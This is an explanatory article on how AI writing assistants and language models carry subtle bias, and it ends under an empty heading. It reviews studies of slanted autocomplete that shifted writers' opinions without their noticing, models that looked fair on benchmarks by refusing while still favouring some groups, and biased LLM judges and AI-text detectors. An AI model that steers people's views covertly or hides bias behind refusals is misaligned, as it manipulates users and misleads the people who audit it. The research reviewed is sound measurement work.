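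In the first experiment, the assistant offered phrases of about 24 words as people typed. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it "violates the Eighth Amendment", which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

People later rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". In the first experiment, the researchers mixed this question with unrelated ones to hide its purpose. On average, people who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone, roughly as if half of them had moved one step, for example from 3 to 4.

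In the second experiment, people who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those without AI did not move. Measuring opinions beforehand makes this result more convincing, because the shift can't be explained by the groups having disagreed from the start. The effect also appeared across various topics, with both liberal and conservative suggestions, so it is unlikely to be a general drift in one political direction.

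### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people given suggestions accepted none of them. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well, which would mean people can be influenced by reading a suggestion even if they reject it.

Williams-Ceci herself was less definite, telling Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean only that the average shift includes these people. If the average was 0.45 points and they did not shift at all, the other 70 percent would have needed to shift by an average of about 0.64 points (0.45 / 0.7), which is possible.

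A separate figure for the people who accepted no suggestions would also need careful reading, because participants chose whether to accept them. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more. Those who rejected every argument for testing may have liked testing less to begin with, in which case comparing them with the whole control group would make their shift look too small. The second experiment suits this question better because it recorded opinions beforehand.

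### How a suggestion steers the writer

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) show how a suggestion might influence someone who rejects it. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking.

The suggestions often interrupted people who had paused to think. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view, and many accepted anything they didn't disagree with. They then added examples from their own lives, which made the suggested point feel like theirs. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and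 then argued against it, so their topic still came from the assistant.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. For each suggestion people saw on a topic, their essays contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, including suggested text they accepted. The increase was about 2 words if only the words people typed themselves are counted.

Those figures can't show how much the suggestions influenced what people wrote, because autocomplete continues what the writer has started. Someone already writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

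### Why writing might change an opinion

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspect that people come to hold views they have helped to write. She described three ways this could happen:

- Cognitive dissonance: people adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote.
- Self-perception: people infer their opinion from what they wrote.
- Biased scanning: one side's arguments come to mind more easily after writing about them.

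Research without AI gives the general idea some support. In 39 laboratories, 4,898 people wrote essays, and those who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote about something neutral. But having more choice about writing the essay made no significant difference. This is hard to explain by cognitive dissonance, since people should feel less need to justify an essay they had to write. Biased scanning doesn't depend on choice, and it could also explain a shift in people who only read the suggestions. It seems to fit best of the three explanations, although the 2026 experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

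The simplest alternative explanation is that the suggestions contained good arguments people hadn't considered. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this by showing one group a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before they wrote. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, which makes information alone an unlikely explanation. But the two groups also differed in when and how they saw the arguments, so autocomplete may simply be a better way of delivering information. A person can skim a list and forget it, while a suggestion at the cursor is hard to ignore and appears just when the writer needs something to say.

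Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the information explanation. They reason that new arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of that first sentence may be the assistant's own words, so it can't be used to tell when the writer's opinion changed.

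Anchoring is harder to rule out. A suggestion gives the writer a starting point, and people often adjust too little from one. One interviewee accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit weakened the claim but kept its direction. Anchoring explains slanted text well, but it would need a further step, such as self-perception, to explain a change in the later survey.

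Participants are unlikely to have deliberately given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about. It is more plausible that they wanted to appear consistent, since someone who has just praised standardised testing may not want to criticise it a few minutes later. Asking them again after a few weeks would help to distinguish this from a real change of mind.

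### Why writers did not notice

About three-quarters of participants who received AI suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In 2023, only 10 percent of people who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

The question exaggerates how unaware people were, because it asks whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced as if these were the same thing. A participant who found them reasonable but not balanced had no good way to answer. People also answered after writing, when some had already moved towards the assistant's view and so had more reason to find its suggestions balanced.

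Even so, few people thought the assistant had affected them. In 2023, about 34 percent of those who shared its view said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 percent of those who didn't. The interviews suggest that writers thought they were unaffected because they could reject or edit any suggestion and so felt in control. One denied being influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Writers who reject some of the assistant's suggestions control individual sentences, but they don't control which arguments it offers.

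### Warnings did not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither reduced the shift, although telling people should help if they are influenced because they don't notice the slant. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

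The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. If we assume about 275 people in each of four groups and a standard deviation of one point for individual changes in opinion, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be √(1/275 + 1/275) ≈ 0.085. A warning would then have had to reduce the shift by about 0.17 points, or a third of a half-point shift, to produce a significant result.

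Warnings also failed in a test of ordinary assistants with no instruction to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, showed some writers a notice such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Those writers edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than writers who saw no notice, and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version to their own.

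A description of the assistant's values might work better than a general warning. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that describing an AI's values made people rely on it less when writing. It also found that Indian participants accepted more suggestions than Americans. But if reading suggestions is enough to shift people's opinions, accepting fewer of them may not prevent the shift.

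It may be safer to withhold suggestions until the writer has formed a view. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Bhat and colleagues propose that software use a sidebar for suggestions that could change a writer's argument, and show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Both ideas fit the interviews but still need testing.

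### Would an ordinary assistant do this?

The assistants in these experiments were far more one-sided than the ones most people use. Jakesch and colleagues had to stop GPT-3 from following the writer's own opinion, which an ordinary assistant could do.

Current models also tend to argue for the view the user states. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, each model argued against it at least 97 percent of the time on average. When the prompt called it a good idea, the models argued for it between 83 and 93 percent of the time.

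Writers who haven't taken a side may get text that favors one, depending on the model and the issue. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from −2 (against the proposal) to 2 (for it). Grok 4.3 averaged 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. The comparison between models is more reliable than the scores because some supposedly neutral prompts were leading, such as a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

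An ordinary assistant may also exaggerate the opinion a writer already has. Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write about political proposals and then edit a paragraph by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o until it reflected their view. The writers changed the paragraph only 23 percent of the time. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on these paragraphs than based on the ones they wrote themselves. If people come to believe what they help write, such an assistant might make them more extreme in their existing views instead of drawing everyone to one side. This remains a guess, because the study measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' opinions changed.

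They also found the exaggeration hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce it. When they generated several paragraphs and selected the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, the effect fell from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. A company that wants people to like its assistant therefore has little reason to use this method.

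Suggestions may have less effect where people already lean the same way. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, stories written with entirely stereotyped suggestions were at most slightly more stereotyped than stories written without suggestions. In the 2023 control group, opinions about social media were evenly divided, so there was room to move them in either direction.

### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues expected their participants' change of opinion to be temporary. Waldron reported in 2023 that the team was looking into how long it lasts, but the 2026 experiments again measured only short-term change. Dolan says it is unknown whether the change lasts for weeks or months.

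Regular use could make the effect stronger or weaker. Two of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees came to trust the assistant so much that they started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Three others found it constantly intrusive, and one of them typed faster to keep the suggestions from appearing. An experiment could measure people's opinions before, during and after several months of using an ordinary assistant. It would show which reaction is more common and whether any change of opinion remains once people stop using the assistant.

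## Why the bias escapes notice and how each method finds it

Most people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete called its suggestions balanced. The people in the other cases would probably have missed the bias too, because each saw only one side of the comparison.

| Case | What one person sees | What would reveal the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Care records | A summary about one woman | A summary of the same record with a man in it |
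| Letters and career plans | A text about one candidate | A text with the same facts and another name |
| Replies to users | The reply to her own request | The reply to the same request in another style |
| Political answers | An answer about one side | An answer to the matching question about the other side |
| Polished writing | Her own draft and the edited version | The edits to many other people's drafts |
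| Autocomplete | The arguments the assistant suggests | The arguments it never suggests |

In most of these cases, the reader would have to produce the missing text herself, which few people would think of doing.

### Fluent and inoffensive text

Clumsy writing makes readers cautious, but models rarely write clumsily. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research by Wu and Aji in which language models acting as judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. People may be no better, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that human raters also overlook misinformation and give too much weight to signs of authority. This research is about errors. To find out whether fluency also hides slant, someone would have to give readers fluent and clumsy versions of the same slanted text.

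Automatic filters miss the bias because they look for offensive content. Training removes much of that content, and *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes training as effective against explicit hate speech and overt stereotypes. But "Despite her limitations, she is independent" contains nothing that a toxicity filter would flag. A stricter filter wouldn't help, because most sentences with "despite" are harmless.

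Sentiment analysis can even score a biased portrayal as favorable. Desimone and Alonso Alemany object to toxicity metrics, word lists and fixed emotion labels because some limiting portrayals are positive on the surface. A story about a blind woman who inspires everyone at work, for example, would get a very high sentiment score.

### Benchmarks that ask directly

Standard bias tests often ask a model for its opinion of a group, and developers have trained models to answer such questions carefully. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three existing tests. One, the Bias Benchmark for QA, includes questions the model doesn't have enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people "didn't work hard enough to keep their job". GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the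 time. On the other two tests, it wrote about different groups with similar sentiment and made nearly the same decisions about them.

Bai and colleagues then tried a less direct task, adapted from a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. They gave the model a list of words and two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and asked it to write one label after each word. The score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

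Here a and b are the labels, A and B are the words that stereotypes link to a and b, respectively, and N is the number of times the model paired them. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" to seven, five of them in science. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another, it gave "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

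The eight models, which included Claude 3 Opus and three versions of Llama 2, showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The scores indicate the direction of the bias more reliably than its strength, because the model has to pick a label for each word and a slight preference for one label can decide every answer.

Bai and colleagues also tested the decisions models make. In one test, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings. The reported test statistic implies that about 61 percent of the decisions went against the marginalised group, compared with the 50 percent expected without bias.

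GPT-4's bias was much clearer when it had to choose between a man and a woman than when it considered one person at a time. When asked only about female students, it said they should study science 91 percent of the time and the humanities 100 percent. A researcher who asked only about women would find little wrong with these answers.

The word pairings also predicted GPT-4's decisions. Each one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would turn an even chance into about 73 percent. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have stayed consistent with the list it had just written. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, which makes the decisions less realistic.

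These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap between direct and indirect tests has appeared again since. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the word test to "transgender" and "cisgender". The models it tested showed no bias when asked explicitly, but in most cases they paired the negative words with "transgender".

### Refusals that look like fairness

A model can also pass a test by refusing to answer, even if it still favours some groups over others. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, asked ten open models which of ten groups was most likely to fit a description, such as "a promotable employee" or "a healthcare scammer". The models often refused, but when the researchers suppressed the refusals, every model favoured some groups.

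Refusing is the right response when a model is asked which nationality commits the most fraud, because it can't fairly name one group. But the result shows that a benchmark shouldn't count such refusals as evidence of equal treatment elsewhere. When a council asks for a summary of a care record, the model has to choose its words, and those choices can still be biased.

### Do test scores predict bias in longer texts?

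*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests of gender and occupation with more realistic writing tasks. One of the short tests measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow a phrase like "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on a realistic task only as often as would be expected by chance. Results on one realistic task mostly didn't predict results on another either, so a model that writes fair bedtime stories may not write fair user profiles.

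With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Even so, anyone who relies on a short test to choose a model for care summaries needs evidence that the test predicts bias in those summaries. The same applies to the word pairings of Bai and colleagues.

Scores also change with the wording of the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, kept the answer options fixed and changed the prompt's setting. Models chose the stereotyped option more often when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. The difference was significant in four of the six models given the most detailed test, and the largest increase was 9 percentage points. But the task was to choose what "most people would consider typical", so choosing more stereotyped options for 1990 could be a reasonable estimate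 of what people thought then. *DeFrame* (2026) found that measured bias also depends on whether a question is framed positively or negatively, and recommends testing both.

### How many texts a comparison needs

Even with the right texts, a small difference takes a large sample to find. Suppose a phrase appears in 5 percent of texts about one group and 6 percent of texts about another. The number of texts needed per group is

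n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The p's are the two shares. For a test at the 5 percent level, z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96, and for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The researcher would expect about 408 texts with the phrase in one group and 489 in the other. If the shares were 5 and 10 percent, about 430 texts per group would be enough. If they were 5 and 5.5 percent, it would take about 31,200 per group.

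The number of summaries needed depends on the desired chance of detection as well as the threshold for significance. With 240 of Gemma's summaries for each sex, a test of the word "despite" has only about an even chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 470 for each sex.

Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. Whether a summary includes a phrase depends largely on the source record, and both texts in a pair share that record. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the first text has the phrase, and c the share in which only the second does. The number of pairs needed is

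n = 7.85 × [b + c − (c − b)²] / (c − b)²

Suppose both texts have the phrase in 4 percent of pairs. Then the shares of pairs in which only one text has it are b = 0.01 and c = 0.02, and the researcher needs about 2,350 pairs instead of 8,150 texts per group. If the two texts in a pair are no more alike than any other two, b is 0.047, c is 0.057, and the researcher needs about 8,150 pairs. Pairing therefore helps most in tasks like summarising, where the source largely determines the output, and least in open-ended stories.

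These formulas assume that the researcher chose the phrase in advance. If she tests 1,000 words, chance could make about 50 look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.06, and the comparison of 5 and 6 percent then needs about 24,900 texts per group. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Rickman used, is less strict because it allows a small share of false findings among the reported words. The researcher can also search half of the texts for promising words and test only those words on the other half.

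### Contrastive phrase analysis, step by step

Counting single words misses longer expressions, and a list made in advance misses whatever its author didn't think of. The method that Desimone and Alonso Alemany published in April 2026 looks for phrases without such a list. It starts from the paired stories about characters with and without a disability, and then works as follows:

1. Reduce words to their dictionary forms and group phrases that have the same main words in any order. "Faced several obstacles" and "obstacles he had faced" then count as one item, which makes rare wordings easier to compare.
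2. Score each item by the log ratio of its frequencies in the two sets of stories. If a phrase appears 60 times in the disability stories and 20 times in an equally large control set, its score is log 3 ≈ 1.10.
3. Remove words that describe the group itself, such as "dyslexic". Remove rare items too, with a minimum of 40 uses for single words and 10 for phrases with four main words. Finally, drop any score between −0.5 and 0.5.
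4. Take three-sentence passages from the disability stories, with a term for disability in the middle sentence, and add up the scores of the phrases in each. A short phrase inside a longer one doesn't count twice.
5. Have experts read the passages with the highest totals and judge whether they could do harm.

In the high-scoring example, Ana proves that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support. In the low-scoring one, Juan goes through a park in his wheelchair, enjoys the scenery and passes friends laughing together. If each listed phrase counts once, the scores add up to about 29.4 for Ana's passage and −2.8 for Juan's.

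The last step is the method's main advantage, because an expert reads a few whole passages instead of thousands of stories or a list of words without context. The negative scores can also reveal omissions, such as ordinary experiences that are less common in the disability stories.

The statistics are weaker. The cut-off of 0.5 is roughly one standard deviation of the scores Desimone and Alonso Alemany got from random splits of the texts. If those scores follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie beyond one standard deviation, so the cut-off lets through many differences that could be due to chance.

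Four of the items in Ana's passage also have the same score, 4.42, and together account for 60 percent of the total. This is probably because none of them appeared in the control stories. That would make their scores infinite, and the method replaces infinite scores with the largest finite one. Two of the four are about barriers and about being "inclusive and accessible", which a story about disability might mention for good reason.

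The published demonstration covers one model and two example passages and includes no expert ratings, so the method seems most useful for finding phrases to test on a new set of stories.

### What each method can and can't find

| Method | Detects | Misses | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Words that are more common for one group, including unexpected ones | Order, emphasis and meaning in context | A word means much the same in every text |
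| Trained classifiers | Qualities of whole sentences, such as agency | Anything they have no label for | They are equally accurate for both groups |
| Counterfactual pairs | The effect of changing one attribute | Bias linked to attributes nobody changed | Nothing else changed, and the attribute should make no difference |
| LLM judges | Tone, framing and dismissed arguments in large samples | Slants that the judge shares | The judge applies the standard a careful person would |
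| Contrastive phrase analysis | Typical phrases for each group, without a list made in advance | Rare phrases, order and emphasis | Phrases with the same main words mean the same thing |
| Human ratings | Differences that people notice and care about | Faint patterns, and biases that the raters share | The raters resemble the real readers |
| Time series | Changes in large bodies of published writing | The cause of a change | Nothing else changed at the same time |
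| Randomised experiments | Effects on what people write or think | Slow or rare effects | The task resembles ordinary use |

Counterfactual pairs and randomised experiments control what differs between the groups of texts, while counts, classifiers, judges and ratings measure the difference. Most of the stronger studies combine both kinds of method. Rickman combined pairs with word counts, and Hossain and colleagues combined random assignment with a classifier.

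The best measure depends on the kind of bias. Counting every word worked for the care summaries because no one could have predicted Gemma's habit of writing "despite". A trained classifier identified agentic sentences well, while word lists did badly. Political answers need a judge model or a person, because word counts don't show whether an answer states an argument to support it or to dismiss it.

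### Judges that share the bias

LLM judges are the only practical way to check the framing of thousands of texts, but they are biased too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose items described in AI-written prose more often than people did. A model may therefore be an unreliable judge of whether AI polishing improves a text.

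Researchers often use several judges or reverse the order of the texts, which reduces random error and position preferences but not a bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People apparently meant something more by "wordy" than the number of words. Judges that agree with each other could all be treating length as wordiness.

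Overall agreement can also hide a judge's failures. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that judges recognised more than 96 percent of valid outputs but less than 25 percent of invalid ones. Suppose a judge with those rates checks 100 texts, of which 10 are slanted. It would pass about 86 of the 90 fair texts and catch 2 or 3 of the slanted ones, so it would be right about 89 percent of the time while missing about three-quarters of the slanted texts. The study tested validity, not slant, so the rates may differ, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that rarely objects. The researchers recommend letting a minority of judges veto an output and correcting the results with a small set of human labels.

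Models are also unreliable at checking themselves. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to moderate its own biased answers, it largely failed to find the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) used the same kind of word test but asked ChatGPT how its answer might be wrong, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias. That question could help someone who already suspects a problem, but it also needs testing on unbiased answers, because a model might find fault with any answer when asked this way.

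A judge is easier to trust after it has been tested on texts with a known slant and on matched texts with none. Rickman rejected a sentiment scorer after such a check. Comparing the judge with people is also worthwhile, although people can share a bias too.

### Synthetic prompts and tiny differences

Most tests use prompts that researchers or models wrote, and real users may write differently. Chalkidis found that fixed templates exaggerated political slant. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) found better support for synthetic text in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences and measured how each name changed a model's labels. One sentence described a country whose funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", so the right label was "not credible" whichever country was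 named. Bias scores from synthetic and real sentences were closely correlated, mostly between 0.8 and 0.98.

The two findings are compatible. A high correlation means that the names rank in much the same order with both kinds of sentence, but the size of the bias can still differ. Elbouanani and colleagues also standardised the scores, which removes most differences in size, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite some of the real sentences to remove clues about the person. Synthetic prompts therefore seem good enough for finding which names a model favours, but less reliable for estimating how strongly it favours them in ordinary use. The models chose labels rather than writing text, so the test provides little evidence about longer writing.

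Very large samples, by contrast, can make even tiny differences statistically significant. With about 750,000 texts per group, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 5.0 and 5.1 percent in the share of texts containing a phrase. That is one extra text per thousand, and statistical significance would not show whether it matters to anyone. The number of data points can also mislead. Elbouanani and colleagues collected 1.9 billion, but these come from combining a few thousand names with about a thousand sentences per task, in several languages, models and prompt formats. A study should report the size of a difference in units a reader can judge, such as extra uses per hundred texts.

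### Detecting AI text is a different task

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is fair. Reference letters, for example, can be slanted or even-handed whether a person or a model writes them. Authorship can also be unclear. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that most definitions of LLM-generated text are broad enough to include text that a model only paraphrased or translated.

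Some research on AI's influence, such as that of Sourati and colleagues, depends on detectors. If a detector makes more errors for some groups, those errors can distort the research's estimates and lead to false accusations against students.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. All the essays were human-written, so every "AI" label was an error. For each detector, they tested the effects of gender, race, economic status and whether the student was still learning English, for a total of 64 effects. After a Bonferroni correction, 47 were significant, but only 12 also accounted for more than 5 percent of what the regression explained. Most detectors were more likely to mislabel essays by English learners, though usually by a small margin. Economic status had mixed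 effects, and several detectors more often flagged essays by students who were not disadvantaged.

Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White English learners. Part of that difference may come from sample size, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White English learners and only 1,221 by White English learners. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. For the best one, Desklib, the group averages never differed by more than 0.007.

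The cause of the errors is less clear. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and English learners often write more predictably than native speakers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found the reverse in Czech, where learners' essays were less predictable on average. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that some differences between groups may come from the conditions in which people usually write. Whatever their first language, students who follow a strict essay format may write more like a model than students who write freely.

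## How small repeated patterns could change social norms

If a model writes about women a little more warmly than about men, a single letter won't change anyone's idea of how to describe a woman. The worry is that millions of such letters could. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Models write or edit a large share of the text that people read.
2. Most of that text comes from a few models, which share some of their biases.
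3. People therefore meet the same pattern again and again.
4. They come to see it as normal.
5. They reproduce it when they write and speak without a model.
6. Later models learn from the result and strengthen the pattern.

A norm could change without the last step, but the change would then have little reason to keep growing.

### What volume does and what feedback does

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Give every text a score for some quality, such as how communal its language about women is, and set the average before AI at 0. If models write a share s of all text, and their texts score d higher on average, the new average is

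(1 − s) × 0 + s × d = s × d

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.2 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.06 standard deviations. This shift doesn't depend on the number of texts, so it would be the same for a hundred times as much text with the same share from models. The shift is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average new text would be more communal than about 52 percent of the old ones instead of 50 percent.

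The average moves further only if writers or models respond to the text around them. Suppose they can respond once per round, and the average in each round is 0.7 × (writers' score) + 0.3 × (models' score). The table shows the average after ten rounds.

| | Models stay at 0.2 | Each new model adds 0.2 to the last average |
|---|---|---|
| Writers stay at 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Writers adopt the last average | 0.19 | 0.60 |

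If writers adapt to fixed models, the drift stops near 0.2, because the writers can't move past what they are copying. If models adapt to fixed writers, it stops near 0.09. The average rises without limit, by 0.06 every round, only when both adapt.

Even then, the speed of change depends on how readily people adapt. If writers moved only a tenth of the way towards each new average, the average would reach about 0.15 after ten rounds instead of 0.60. The size of the AI share therefore determines very little unless people change how they write and new models add to the change.

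### How much text comes from models

About 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to the best recent estimate (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

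They used two AI detectors and corrected for the errors of both. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 30 percent of all pages, wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones and catches 80 percent of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 33 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rates largely from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, and the detection rates from texts of known origin. They let the false alarm rates differ by language, length and type of site.

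| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. The most central sites include the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and less central ones include a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The two least central groups of sites accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

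The share of pages therefore overstates how much AI text people come across. A site's centrality can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend there. By that measure, the most central group got 30 percent of the time over the whole period but had only 4 percent of the pages. Weighting the August 2026 figures by time instead of pages would give an AI share between 15 and 21 percent. Real readers don't follow links at random, but they probably also spend more time on the Financial Times than on the rabbit breeder's site.

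A page also counts in full if a model only edited it, so the 24 percent does not measure s, the share of text that carries the shift in the simple model.

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that around 10 percent of academic papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, show signs of a model's involvement. That fits an early 2024 survey in which 9 percent of researchers reported using models frequently or very frequently for writing tasks.

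Neither estimate covers private writing. Care records, job applications and most emails never appear on the open web, and the best evidence of unequal treatment comes from these kinds of text. Bias in them can still affect the people they describe, but later models are less likely to learn from it.

### Do different models push the same way?

Models from different vendors shared a libertarian lean on social questions and a warmer tone in messages to women, but they differed on other measures. Only one of the two newer models that summarised care records showed a gender bias, and the tests with children's phrases found opposite biases in different vendors' models.

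Opposite biases partly cancel in the average. Suppose one model writes half of all AI text and shifts it by 0.2, another writes 30 percent and also shifts it by 0.2, and a third writes 20 percent and shifts it by −0.1. The average shift in AI text is 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.14. If 30 percent of all text comes from models, the overall average moves by 0.042, compared with 0.06 if all three models shifted their text by 0.2.

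Different models may have opposite biases, which is a good objection to the claim that AI is pushing a whole society in one direction. The objection is much weaker for a council that buys one tool for all its social workers, because they all read summaries from the same model, and an opposite bias in a model used elsewhere doesn't correct those summaries.

### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

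The strongest evidence that people reproduce a model's patterns concerns vocabulary. In writing, a word like "delve" may appear more often just because people paste in what a model wrote. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by studying conversation. Their updated analysis covers 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026, which they selected with a classifier that recognises unscripted speech.

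The researchers identified words ChatGPT favours by having several GPT models edit human texts and comparing word frequencies before and after. For each favoured word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency matched that of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release. If the favoured word's frequency rises above that of the mix after the release, ChatGPT is a likely cause.

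"Delve" rose to about 44 percent above its control in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was 32 percent in education podcasts and 31 percent in business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. The word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with invented release dates well before the real one, the effect was close to zero.

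They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58 percent of the time and the other 23 percent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

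People can evidently pick up wording from a model without realising it, and keep using it for at least a few minutes. The podcasts suggest that the effect can also be widespread. But the size of this effect on wording is a poor guide to how easily a stereotype would spread, because someone who believes that women make good leaders has a reason to resist a sentence that suggests otherwise, while nobody has a reason to resist "mug".

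In the podcast analysis, words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer in speech. This is a problem for the argument about norms, because much stylistic bias consists of leaving things out. If people copy a model's additions but not its omissions, they could start praising women's warmth more without mentioning their achievements less. However, the analysis counted single words, and a habit of omitting achievements may spread differently from a habit of avoiding a word.

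### People stopped saying "delve"

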